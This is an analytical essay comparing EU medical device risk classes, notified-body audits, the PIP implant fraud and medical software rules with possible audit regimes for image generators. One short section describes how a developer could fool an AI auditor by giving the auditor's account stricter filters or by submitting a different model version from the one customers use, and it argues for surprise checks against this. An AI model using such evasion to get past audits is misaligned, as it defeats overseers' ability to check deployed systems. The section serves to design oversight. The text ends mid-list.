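# EU medical device classes as a model for deciding how strictly image generators are audited

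## How EU medical device classes decide who checks a product

Should an image generator be audited more strictly in a hospital or on a social platform than in an advertising studio? An image generator is an AI model, or a product built on one, that produces or alters pictures from text, images or other data. Training a good model is expensive and running it for one more customer is cheap, so developers tend to train one model and then sell access to it or publish it for other companies to adapt. The same model can end up in a photo editor, in a social network where anyone can upload a picture of a stranger, and in a tool that cleans up noisy medical scans. An advertising studio that gets a bad picture has to try again, whereas an error in a medical scan might hide a tumour.

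An audit is a structured check of a product or its maker against stated criteria. Regulators could hold an image generator to one standard everywhere, or they could vary the strictness of the audit with the deployment setting, meaning who uses the product, where and for what purpose. The European Union has done something similar with medical devices since the 1990s. EU law sorts devices into four risk classes by the purpose their makers state, and the class determines whether anyone outside the company checks the product, and how closely. The match is imperfect because people may use a device for something other than its stated purpose.

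The EU currently regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A related law, the IVDR (2017/746), covers in vitro diagnostic tests, which examine samples such as blood and tissue outside the body.

### The four classes and what each one triggers

The classes are I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest. A wheelchair is class I. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together representatives of all member states under a chair from the European Commission, lists it with hospital beds and walking aids in *Practical issues and examples* (2021). An injection needle is class IIa because it makes its own opening in the skin, which the MDCG's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021) counts as surgically invasive, and stays there for well under an hour. Contact lens fluid is class IIb because one of the rules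 names it. A pacemaker is class III, like other implants that run on a power source.

Few laypeople would guess that the lens fluid ranks above the needle. The classes follow 22 rules in Annex VIII of the MDR, which are based on factors such as how long a device stays in the body, which part of the body it touches and whether it delivers energy or drugs. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices* labels the upper three classes moderate risk, moderate to high risk and high risk. It also states that the maker determines the class by comparing the device's purpose with the rules. The maker must also record which rule it applied and why.

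Before selling a device, the maker has to show that it meets the legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment in the MDR. For most class I devices, such as wheelchairs, the maker does this alone. It draws up the technical documentation (the file that describes the design, the tests and the risks), signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is called self-declaration, and no outsider checks the product before it goes on sale.

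Above class I, a notified body must take part, which is an independent organisation that a member state designates and the maker pays. The maker chooses it from among those designated for that type of device, so makers could shop around for a lenient one. Several provisions address this risk. A maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees. A lead auditor generally should not handle the same maker for more than three years in a row.

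A notified body does two jobs. It audits the company's quality management system, the written procedures by which the company designs, makes and monitors its products. This job is much the same for classes IIa, IIb and III. The notified body audits the company at least once every 12 months, with visits to the premises, and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which the auditors test a sample of devices. It also reviews the technical files of particular products, and this job depends on the class.

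| Class | Who checks before sale | Technical files a notified body reads | Regular safety reports by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The maker alone. A notified body joins only for sterile devices, measuring functions and reusable surgical instruments, and looks only at those aspects | None, apart from those aspects | A surveillance report, updated when necessary, which authorities can request |
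| IIa | The maker and a notified body | At least one representative device for each category of devices | At least every two years |
| IIb | The maker and a notified body | At least one representative device for each generic device group; for most implants, every device | At least once a year |
| III | The maker and a notified body | Every device | At least once a year; the notified body must review each report |

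The table gives the usual route, but makers can also choose procedures in which the notified body examines a specimen of the product or verifies production. Makers of implants below class III have to send their safety reports to the notified body too.

A representative device is one that the notified body picks from a generic device group, which is a set of devices with similar purposes or a common technology. In choosing, the body considers how novel the technology is and what earlier assessments found. Its sampling plan must cover every device under a certificate while the certificate is valid, which can be up to five years. A class IIa product may therefore be on sale for years before anyone outside the company examines its file. For a class III product, the notified body's own specialists examine the file before the product goes on sale. People with clinical expertise review the clinical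 evidence, and the body can demand further tests. For class III implants, a panel of outside experts may also have to review the clinical evidence.

Once a class III device has passed the full review, its maker must still get the notified body's approval before making any change that could affect safety or performance. For a company that retrains its software every few months, this would probably be the most burdensome requirement in the regulation.

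Regulators can also change how thoroughly a device is checked without changing its class. The MDR originally exempted a dozen kinds of class IIb implant, including sutures, dental fillings, screws and clips, from the review of every device. *New European Commission Delegated Regulations on Medical Devices* (2026), a client note from the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, describes how the Commission lengthened that list with effect from 19 July 2026, which the law allows for well-established technologies. *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1359 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1451* (2026), a notice from the notified body BSI, covers the same change and a companion measure that exempts more implants and class III devices from a requirement on clinical investigations (studies on people). None of these products moved to a lower class, so anyone who adapts the system to another kind of product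 can set the number of classes and the depth of the checks separately.

Whatever a device's class, its maker must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. "Serious incident" covers only death, serious deterioration of a person's health, and public health threats. It would not cover humiliation or fraud, which are among the harms that people fear most from generated pictures.

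### Intended purpose, and how the rules use it

Everything above depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for the product. Under Article 2 of the MDR, this includes what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials or statements", and in its own clinical evaluation. A maker therefore cannot rely on the words "for wellness only" in its manual if it promises a diagnosis in its online shop.

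The maker is not entirely free to decide a device's stated use. A notified body may restrict the device's purpose to certain groups of patients, and its procedures must require makers to submit planned changes in the stated use for approval. Makers must also consider foreseeable misuse when they analyse risks, but this misuse does not determine the device's class.

Annex VIII opens with instructions for applying its 22 rules. Four of these instructions matter most. Point 3.1 bases classification on the device's intended purpose. Under point 3.3, software that drives a device or influences its use takes that device's class, while software independent of any device is classified on its own. Point 3.4 classifies a device that is not meant solely or mainly for one part of the body by its "most critical specified use". Under point 3.5, if several rules, or several parts of one rule, fit the intended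 purpose, the strictest applies.

A hypothetical metal clip closes a blood vessel and stays in the body permanently. Its instructions name two uses, in vessels of the gut and in arteries of the brain. Rule 8 puts implants in class IIb by default, but moves them to class III if the maker intends them for direct contact with the heart, the central nervous system or the central circulatory system. The MDR's list of vessels in the central circulatory system includes the arteries of the brain.

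The clip's purpose is taken from its instructions, so nobody has to find out how surgeons actually use it (3.1). The clip is not tied to one part of the body, so it is classified by the more critical of its two stated uses, which is in the brain (3.4). Two parts of Rule 8 then apply, one for implants in general and one for the central circulatory system, and the stricter one sets the class (3.5). Every clip in the box is therefore class III, including those that will be used in gut surgery. If the maker also sells a program that guides the surgeon in placing the clip, the program is class III as well (3.3).

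If the maker removes the brain from the clip's instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation, the clip drops to class IIb, even though it is made of the same metal in the same factory. Clips are also on the list of implants exempt from the requirement that every device be reviewed, so the notified body may start by reviewing the file of a similar product instead. The clip's class does not change if a surgeon then uses it in a brain anyway.

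This approach is reasonable because the maker can work out the class before selling anything, test the product for a known use, and avoid having to answer in advance for every use a customer may think of. But it also makes the strictness of the check depend on words the maker chose. That seems acceptable for a surgical clip, because surgeons are trained, few in number and accountable for how they use it. Much less of this is true when anyone with a phone can use the product.

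Point 3.4 concerns parts of the body and covers only uses the maker has specified, so it is not a general rule that the worst of a product's many uses decides its class. Point 3.5 is more useful for software with several functions, but it also starts from the intended purpose. Neither point covers a use that the maker never mentioned.

### Why general-purpose software stays outside

Software is assigned a class only if it is a medical device. Article 2 of the MDR defines a medical device as something the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, treatment or the monitoring of disease. Recital 19, part of the explanatory preamble, excludes "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting", as well as software for lifestyle and well-being. A recital is not binding in the way an article is, but this one follows from the Article 2 definition.

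If a hospital's press office uses an ordinary image generator to illustrate a leaflet about diabetes, device law doesn't apply, which seems right. The generator is still not a medical device even if a doctor in the same hospital uses it to sharpen a grainy scan, provided the company behind it never offered it for such work. The doctor and the hospital may be breaking other rules, but no notified body will have checked the generator.

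The MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), revised in June 2025, explicitly excludes risk of harm as a criterion for whether software is a medical device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the maker of a qualifying product works out its class. For software, this mostly means applying Rule 11, which grades programs by the harm that a wrong medical decision could do.

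Under the same guidance, a program that boosts contrast or sharpens edges in a medical image may qualify as a device if it does so to support a decision about a patient. A program that changes how data look for "embellishment/cosmetic or compatibility purposes" does not readily qualify, even if it runs the same code.

Duties under the MDR fall on whoever makes the medical claim. The regulation defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. If a start-up adapts a general image model to scans and sells the result to radiologists, the start-up is the manufacturer and has to find a notified body. The developer of the underlying model made no medical claim and has no duties under device law. It may have duties under other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which has its own categories for such models.

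A hospital faces lighter checks on a tool it builds for its own use. When a health institution makes a device and uses it only in-house, the MDR's general safety requirements still apply, but most of its other rules do not, provided the institution meets certain conditions. For instance, it must work under a quality management system and explain why no product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well.

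Under device law, an image generator that moves from an advertising studio into a hospital is checked only if its maker makes a medical claim for it. The exclusion makes sense for word processors and e-mail, which the MDCG's guidance also leaves outside device law. It is harder to defend for a product sold on its ability to draw or alter whatever the user asks for, since its maker can profit from medical use without declaring it. The decision whether to copy the exclusion should depend heavily on how often that happens with image generators.

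### How a class is contested

The maker proposes the class, and for classes above I, a notified body usually reviews it. The notified body must verify that the product is a device and that the class is right. Under Article 51(2), if the two cannot agree, the dispute goes to the national regulator, called the competent authority, in the country where the maker has its registered office. If the notified body is in another member state, the authority consults its counterpart there before deciding. It then informs the MDCG and the Commission of its decision, which is available to others on request. DNV's *IVDR classification*, a notified body's article about diagnostic tests, notes that under both regulations the maker and the notified body must respect the outcome.

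This procedure depends on a notified body objecting, but a maker that wrongly puts its product in class I, or wrongly decides its software is not a device, has no notified body. Those mistakes surface only if a national authority looks at products already on the market or someone complains. Any scheme that lets the maker choose between self-declaration and an outside check will have the same weakness, and the temptation to misclassify is strongest at that boundary, where a maker can avoid paying for an audit.

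The Commission can also step in, at a member state's request under Article 51(3) or on its own initiative under Article 51(4), but it must consult the MDCG first. It can decide how the Annex VIII rules apply to a device or group of devices, which settles disputes about what the rules mean. It can also depart from the rules and reclassify a device or group "for reasons of public health based on new scientific evidence" or because of information from incident reports and market checks. Reclassification lets regulators respond when a type of product turns out to be riskier than its class reflected. The Commission acts through an implementing regulation, and a committee of member states gives its opinion before adoption.

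Member states rarely ask the Commission to reclassify a product. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* came out of a complaint about the reclassification, in December 2022, of brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes. Commission officials told the inquiry that the underlying request, from six member states, was the first since the MDR entered into force in 2017. They also pointed out that the MDR sets no threshold for "new scientific evidence" and no method for assessing it. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, said the Commission should verify that the evidence is comprehensive and represents the latest research before it reclassifies a product. In this case, the Commission had only checked that the member states' sources supported their request. Meeting the Ombudsman's standard would take a lot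 of work and time for a technology like image generation, on which hundreds of papers appear every month.

A maker can challenge an authority's decision before a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret a provision. The MDCG acknowledges at the front of its classification guidance that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law, but makers and notified bodies still use the guidance every day. *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026), a notice from the American testing and certification organisation NSF, reports that the MDCG updated the guidance in April 2026, mainly with clarifications.

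All of these procedures start from written rules, which legislators are now changing. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), put forward in December 2025, would simplify both the MDR and the IVDR. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend Annex VIII, among other parts. The Spanish health news site Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026.

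## Breast and joint implants: moved to the top class, and what the checks then missed

The Commission could already reclassify devices under Directive 93/42/EEC, the 1993 law that preceded the MDR. It moved breast implants from class IIb to class III in 2003, and hip, knee and shoulder replacements in 2005. France and the United Kingdom requested both changes. Meanwhile, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling its breast implants with silicone that nobody had approved for that use. It continued for about seven years after the move to class III, with a valid certificate from a notified body.

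### Two moves from class IIb to class III

The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) fills barely two pages, and the only reason it gives for the change of class is a wish for the "highest possible level of safety". It includes no complication rates or incidents and cites no studies. Some research was available, since the European Commission (2001) had referred to a study for the European Parliament on the health risks of silicone in a paper on breast implants. The directive doesn't show whether that study persuaded anybody to change the class.

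The case for reclassifying joint implants was much fuller. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2005/50/EC* (2005) starts with the risk that an implant fails and the patient needs a second operation, which it says is significantly greater for hips and knees because they bear weight. Shoulder replacements were a newer technique, and replacing a failed one could cause serious medical problems. Surgeons were operating on more young people, whose implants had to last for decades, but makers often had no long-term data when they began selling them. Makers also kept altering their designs, and seemingly minor changes to trouble-free implants had led to early failures. FDAnews' *New EC Rule Addresses Hip, Knee and Shoulder Joint Replacements* traces the request for reclassification to the British regulator's concerns about the performance of hip implants. However, the directive gives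 no failure rates, so readers can't check how large the problem was.

Both moves added a design check for makers using full quality assurance, the most comprehensive procedure. Previously, a notified body had to approve only the maker's quality system. In class III, it also had to examine the product's design dossier, and for joints the Commission stressed that this included later design changes. Breast implants already on sale had to go through the new assessment before 1 March 2004. Joint makers had until September 2009 or 2010, depending on the procedure they had used. Even so, the trade association Eucomed was frustrated by the 2005 directive, according to Clinica's *European industry voices anger over joint reclassification Directive*.

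Some joint replacements changed class without any change in how they were checked, because their makers had used the alternative procedure of examining a specimen, which was identical for classes IIb and III. The 2005 directive also contains a sensible test for reclassification. A product should move up when the higher class's procedures would deal better with its particular shortcomings. Severe harm alone doesn't meet that test, because someone also has to explain how the extra check would catch the problem.

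The deployment setting played no part in either move. A breast implant went into class III whether a surgeon used it after cancer treatment or in a cosmetic clinic. The Commission mentioned younger patients when it reclassified artificial joints, but it raised the class for patients of every age. It distinguished between joints by how likely they were to fail and how bad the consequences would be, which is why other joint replacements stayed in class IIb.

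### How PIP passed its audits

PIP's notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, visited its factory in La Seyne-sur-Mer, France, eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its silicone implants with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Before each visit, employees hid the containers and the paperwork. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that he had ordered this. During those ten years, TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

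The design review required for class III could not detect this fraud, because the dossier described the approved gel and even a very careful reviewer could have found it satisfactory. To discover that the factory was using a different gel, someone had to open an implant, inspect the storeroom unannounced, or compare the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold.

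After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market the same month. PIP collapsed almost at once. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received its implants, including about 30,000 in France. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

Pharmafile's *Europe wants regulatory reform over PIP implant scandal* quotes a Commission spokesman, Frederic Vincent, who told the BBC that the affair showed "we have to be tougher on medical devices, particularly class III". Breast implants were already in class III, the top class, so legislators could only change the checks themselves.

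### What the courts expected of the auditor

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French discovery. The maker was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes her argument that proper reviews of the business records, unannounced audits and product tests could have exposed PIP and kept its implants off the market. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in April 2015. The court gave its judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) on 16 February 2017.

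The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the 1993 directive put notified bodies under no general obligation to do any of these things. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* explains that once there is evidence that a device may not comply, a notified body must take steps to ensure that the maker meets its obligations. According to Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the judges confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national courts to decide whether patients can sue them.

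This may well be a correct reading of the 1993 text, but it gives an auditor little reason to be curious. An auditor must look harder only once there is evidence of a problem, and one who sees only what the maker has prepared will rarely come across such evidence.

National courts then reached different results about the same factory. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had seen nothing that should have prompted it to do more. In another PIP case in February 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe patients damages, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the commercial court in Toulon had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, France's highest court quashed the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found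 TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, eleven years after the implants were withdrawn. Lawsuits may make auditors more careful, but they are a slow way to find out what an audit should have included.

### Surprise visits, product tests and supervision of the auditors

In September 2013, before any of those final rulings, the Commission responded by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and test recently made products. The recommendation wasn't binding, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes how the Schmitt judgment cast doubt on it.

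The MDR, adopted seven weeks after the judgment, made the five-yearly surprise visits and sample tests compulsory. The auditors may take samples from the market as well as from the factory. For class III devices, they must also test the materials essential to the product and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. PIP would have struggled to pass that last check, which needs no medical expertise.

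Supervision of the notified bodies also became stricter. Member states used to designate and monitor them largely on their own, so a lenient authority in one country could let a careless auditor approve devices for the whole EU market. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have joined the national authority in assessing notified bodies.

Manufacturers still appoint and pay the notified bodies that audit them. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes TÜV Rheinland, PIP's auditor, as "appointed by the manufacturer". PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, so the case doesn't prove that the fees bought leniency, but fees do give a notified body a reason to avoid annoying a customer with searches that the law doesn't require. Compulsory surprise visits largely remove that problem, because every competitor has to make them too.

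### What the reform would loosen

The Commission's reform proposal of December 2025 would undo part of this response. The European Commission wants to change the routine checks as follows:

| Check | MDR now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only "for-cause" |
| Regular audits of the maker | At least once every 12 months | Every two years where the absence of safety issues justifies it |
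| Place of the audit | The maker's premises | Remote audits may replace visits |
| Certificates | Expire after five years at most | No fixed limit; periodic reviews in proportion to risk |
| Further product files in classes IIa and IIb | Sampled throughout the life of the certificate | Only if data from the market raise concerns |
| Oversight of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | No full reassessment; joint teams of national and outside experts take part in monitoring at least every two years |

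The last row is arguably an improvement, since a team that comes every two years has more chances to notice a careless auditor. The Commission also acknowledges that most notified bodies are private, for-profit companies acting in the public interest. It wants the power to set the level and structure of their fees. This would limit price competition, but manufacturers would still choose which body to hire.

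Limiting unannounced audits to "for-cause" ones is harder to defend. A for-cause audit requires an existing reason for suspicion, which is close to the duty the Court of Justice found in the old directive. PIP gave its auditor no such reason for years. Better incident reporting might provide one sooner today, but only after some implants have failed inside patients. The Commission's summary of the change mentions no exception for class III.

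MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, argues that notified bodies could focus on companies with poor compliance records and on safety signals instead of routine file reviews and renewals. This is a fair point about the use of scarce auditors, but a compliance record consists partly of earlier audits, and PIP's record was good enough for it to keep its certificate. The notified bodies' association, Team-NB (2026), has drafted an alternative called risk-adaptive surveillance and wants the law to define "for-cause", a term the proposal uses repeatedly.

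TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies that includes TÜV Rheinland, opposes the draft. It warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the draft would largely abolish unannounced audits and endanger patients. Its members earn money from audits, while MedTech Europe's members save money without them, so neither group is neutral.

The reform isn't law yet. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband (2026) complained the same day that there would be fewer independent checks. The committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband again warned of safety gaps. The member states seem more cautious about certificates,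 because Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, criticises them in its press release *MDR-Reform* for keeping some of the duty to renew. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text, so the five-yearly surprise visit could survive.

### Hiding a model from its auditor

A company could deceive the auditor of an image generator more easily than PIP deceived its auditors, because it would have no containers to move. It could switch on stricter filters for the auditor's account, or submit one version of the model and run another for customers. If a higher class added only a longer technical file, it would not reveal this, just as the design review did not reveal PIP's industrial silicone.

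Surprise checks would also be easier, at least for products open to the public. An auditor could open an ordinary customer account and request pictures without telling the company, much as a notified body may buy a device on the market. For a tool that runs only inside a hospital, the auditor would need a right of access to the installed version. In both cases, someone would have to compare the audited version with the one in use, and the law would have to require this even without evidence of fraud. Otherwise, an auditor who depends on the company for future work would have to insist on the comparison without legal backing.

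## Medical software: the rule that raised most apps a class, and its revision

Medical software moved up a class almost as a whole when the MDR replaced the 1993 directive, whereas breast implants and artificial joints had moved up one product type at a time. Legislators gave software its own classification rule, Rule 11. Most stand-alone programs had been in class I, but Rule 11 puts a program that helps someone make a medical decision in class IIa or higher, where a notified body has to take part in the assessment. A German court has since applied the rule to an app that sends photographs to dermatologists, and the Commission wants to rewrite the rule.

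### From class I to class IIa

The 1993 directive had no separate rule for software. A 2007 amendment classified stand-alone software (programs that are not part of a machine) as an active device, the category for products that run on a power source. The rules for active devices suited machines, raising the class of a product that, for example, delivered energy to the patient or allowed direct diagnosis of vital processes such as the heartbeat. A program that collected a patient's symptoms for a doctor did neither, so it fell into class I by default.

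Rule 11 puts most medical programs in class IIa by default. This class covers software meant to "provide information which is used to take decisions" about diagnosis or treatment. Such software rises to class IIb if those decisions may cause "a serious deterioration of a person's state of health or a surgical intervention", and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

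Software with no bearing on diagnosis, treatment or monitoring is rarely a medical device. One exception in the Medical Device Coordination Group's software guidance (MDCG 2019-11) is an app that helps a woman conceive by calculating her fertile days. If the maker sells much the same calculation for contraception, the app is in class IIb, because a different rule covers contraceptives.

Moving from class I to class IIa is expensive. OpenRegulatory, a firm that sells compliance software to device makers, estimates the auditors' fees alone at €40,000 to €80,000, and the maker also has to complete its documentation because the auditors will review it. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, warns that Rule 11 could further undermine Europe's capacity to innovate. Citeline's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* presents the opposite view, from a consultant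 who spent 300 hours writing a guide to the rule and received about 500 requests for it in a month. The number of requests suggests the rule is at least hard to apply.

### The table behind the rule

Read literally, Rule 11 would put a lot of software in class III, because a wrong decision about a mole or a headache can, in rare cases, lead to death, and the rule sets no minimum likelihood. The guidance makes the rule less strict by using a table that combines how serious the patient's condition is with how much the program's output influences their care.

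| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The guidance adapted the table from a 2014 paper by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group through which regulators from several countries coordinate their rules. A condition is critical, roughly, if the patient could die or suffer lasting disability without a correct and timely diagnosis or treatment. An output "drives" care if it helps a doctor diagnose or treat a patient, or if it detects early signs of disease. It only "informs" care if it lists options or gathers information, and nobody is expected to act on it at once.

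None of the nine cells is class I. The IMDRF had put three of them in its lowest category: software that informs care in a serious condition, and software that drives or informs care in a non-serious one. The MDCG had to put even these in class IIa, because Rule 11 makes that the minimum for software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

Software that drives a device normally takes that device's class, but the table can also override this. RAPS quotes an example from the guidance in which such software is also used to diagnose cancer, so Rule 11 raises it to class III.

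Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes in the June 2025 revision but several useful clarifications, including one on AI. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) adds that the revision clarified the parts on intended purpose, software made of several modules and Rule 11. Some consultants celebrated a new example of class I software, but OpenRegulatory called the situation of class I software a "mess", as it had been in 2020. The new example can't change much, since the guidance isn't binding and the wording of the rule stayed the same.

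### A skin app in class I

Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the dispute between Dermanostic and OnlineDoctor, which both offer online dermatology in Germany, as the best-known one over Rule 11. A patient using Dermanostic's app photographs the affected skin, selects the type of problem and fills in a questionnaire for that problem. A dermatologist reviews the pictures and answers, asks for more if necessary, and sends back a diagnosis, sometimes with treatment suggestions and a prescription. Dermanostic had declared the app a class I device and applied the CE mark without involving a notified body.

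OnlineDoctor took its competitor Dermanostic to court in Hamburg, in accelerated proceedings under competition law. On 10 January 2024, the Regional Court accepted class I for Dermanostic's app. The Higher Regional Court (OLG Hamburg) reversed this on 20 June 2024, in case 3 U 3/24, and barred Dermanostic from offering the app for its stated purpose without certification in class IIa, IIb or III. *Report Produktrecht* lists a September 2023 order by the same court on dermatology software, probably from an earlier round of the same dispute.

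A competitor could sue because German law treats the ban on selling non-compliant devices as a rule of fair market conduct. As Taylor Wessing explains, a maker that certifies its own app in class I saves the time and money its rivals spend on a notified body. That saving is an unfair advantage if the app belongs in a higher class.

Lawsuits like this partly make up for the lack of a notified body's review in class I, because a competitor understands the product and has a strong reason to check its class. National authorities can also intervene, but they don't all check equally closely. OpenRegulatory describes Hamburg as one of the German states where a maker could still sell class I software, and guesses that the authority there may be understaffed.

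That reason is commercial. According to DocCheck, OnlineDoctor had put its app in class I in 2021 under the old directive. Transitional rules allowed it to keep selling the app while it worked towards a class IIa certificate, which it expected in about 2025. Dermanostic had no such grace period. Both companies were bidding for a contract with Techniker Krankenkasse, a large German health insurer, and DocCheck suspects that OnlineDoctor used device law to hurt a rival. The motive doesn't make the legal argument wrong, but if enforcement depends on competitors, nobody may challenge a product that has no close rival, or a market in which every company has chosen class I.

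### Does an app that forwards photographs "provide" information?

Dermanostic argued that its app only passed information on, and that "provide" in Rule 11 (*liefern* in the German version, which can also mean "deliver") required more than that, such as the software's own analysis or assessment. CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software* explains why the appeal court disagreed. The court reasoned that the rule does not require software to produce the information itself, and that distinguishing "simple" from "qualified" information would create uncertainty. Doctors used what the app supplied to make diagnoses, and usually had no other information. The court also reasoned that a narrow reading would undermine the MDR's aim of a high level of health protection.

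The questionnaire also counted against Dermanostic. A patient's answers and own guess at the problem affected which questions came next, and therefore what the dermatologist learned. By supplying medical data it had collected in a structured way, the app influenced the diagnosis even though it never assessed a photograph.

The court remarked in its judgment that software which makes diagnoses itself already falls under Rule 10, the rule for active diagnostic devices. This is hard to reconcile with the MDCG guidance, which applies Rule 11 to software for cancer diagnosis. Neither the court nor Dermanostic had mentioned the guidance, as OpenRegulatory noticed, although OpenRegulatory's comment seems to concern the earlier round.

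Critics objected that the court's reading would cover almost any means of communication. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* points out that the patient provides the information and the app only forwards it, so the court's reading would put every program that forwards diagnostic information in class IIa. OpenRegulatory's examples are the fax machine in a doctor's office, a WhatsApp message to a colleague and a letter written in Microsoft Word. The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), a trade body for digital health companies, complained that doctors have always used paper questionnaires and that digital ones would now face much higher hurdles.

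The examples of WhatsApp and Word are weaker than they look, because their makers state no medical purpose and device law therefore doesn't cover them. Dermanostic did state one, the "asynchronous examination of skin changes", and both parties treated the app as a device, so the court didn't need to decide whether it was one. The objection does work against a plain messaging tool that a company sells specifically for diagnosis. On the court's reading, that tool would be in class IIa even if it did no more than WhatsApp.

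A better criticism may be that the case skipped the question of whether the app was a medical device at all. Under the guidance, software isn't a device if it only stores, archives or communicates data or performs simple searches, and telemedicine systems are listed among communication systems. On that basis, the app might not have needed a class. However, the adaptive questionnaire arguably goes beyond communication because it selects which information reaches the doctor.

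A&O Shearman doubts that review by a notified body would have made patients safer, because the dermatologist can ask for better pictures and no conformity assessment prevents a doctor from misreading them. DocCheck describes such an error in a test by the consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest. A doctor working through Dermanostic mistook a malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, for a harmless change and advised a visit to a doctor within three months. An audit of the software would not have caught the doctor's mistake. The professional association of dermatologists cited the case in a circular warning its members about Dermanostic, but the association had previously had a cooperation agreement with OnlineDoctor. One test case is also weak evidence of the quality of a service that reports more than 300,000 treatments.

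Software can fail in other ways, such as compressing a photograph until the edge of a mole blurs, attaching a picture to the wrong patient's file or skipping the question about bleeding. An auditor can test for all of these. The doctor's right to ask for another picture helps only if the first one looks bad. If the app used an image generator to clean up photographs, the doctor might receive a sharp, plausible picture that was wrong and see no reason to ask for another. The court was therefore probably right to want an outside check, even though that check would miss dermatologists' own errors.

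### A new purpose for the app

The ban covered the app for the purpose Dermanostic had stated. DocCheck reports that the app stayed available for "improving patient management", again self-certified in class I. It also reports that co-founder Alice Martin wrote on LinkedIn that no service had to stop. Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reports that the changed app escaped a ban while the litigation went on.

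If patients still send photographs and receive diagnoses, the new purpose describes much the same activity in different words. There is no notified body to object, so the question goes back to the courts, and only a rival that can afford another lawsuit is likely to bring it there.

Lawyers recommend rewording too. The law firm CMS concluded from the judgment that makers should think very carefully about how they phrase their software's purpose and which functions they include. In borderline cases, these choices can decide whether the MDR applies.

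CMS suspects that Dermanostic wanted device status so that health insurers would pay for the service and it could take part in tenders. Class I offered that status without an outside audit. The CE mark on a higher-class device differs only by the notified body's four-digit number beside it, so most people can't tell the difference. A lowest class with an official mark may therefore attract companies that would otherwise stay outside the system, and their customers may take the mark as proof that somebody has tested the product.

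### The Commission's rewrite

The Commission's December 2025 reform proposal includes a new Rule 11. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports how Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, explained the rule's aims at a conference. According to Alkhayat, the rule should tie software's class more closely to clinical risk, avoid unnecessarily raising the class of software with limited effects on patients, and match the IMDRF's categories.

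The proposed rule covers software meant to "generate an output that confers a clinical benefit" and that serves purposes such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. It starts in class I, but the class rises in these cases:

- to class III for a disease or condition in a critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration
- to class IIb for one in a serious situation, with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or if the output is meant to drive care in a critical situation
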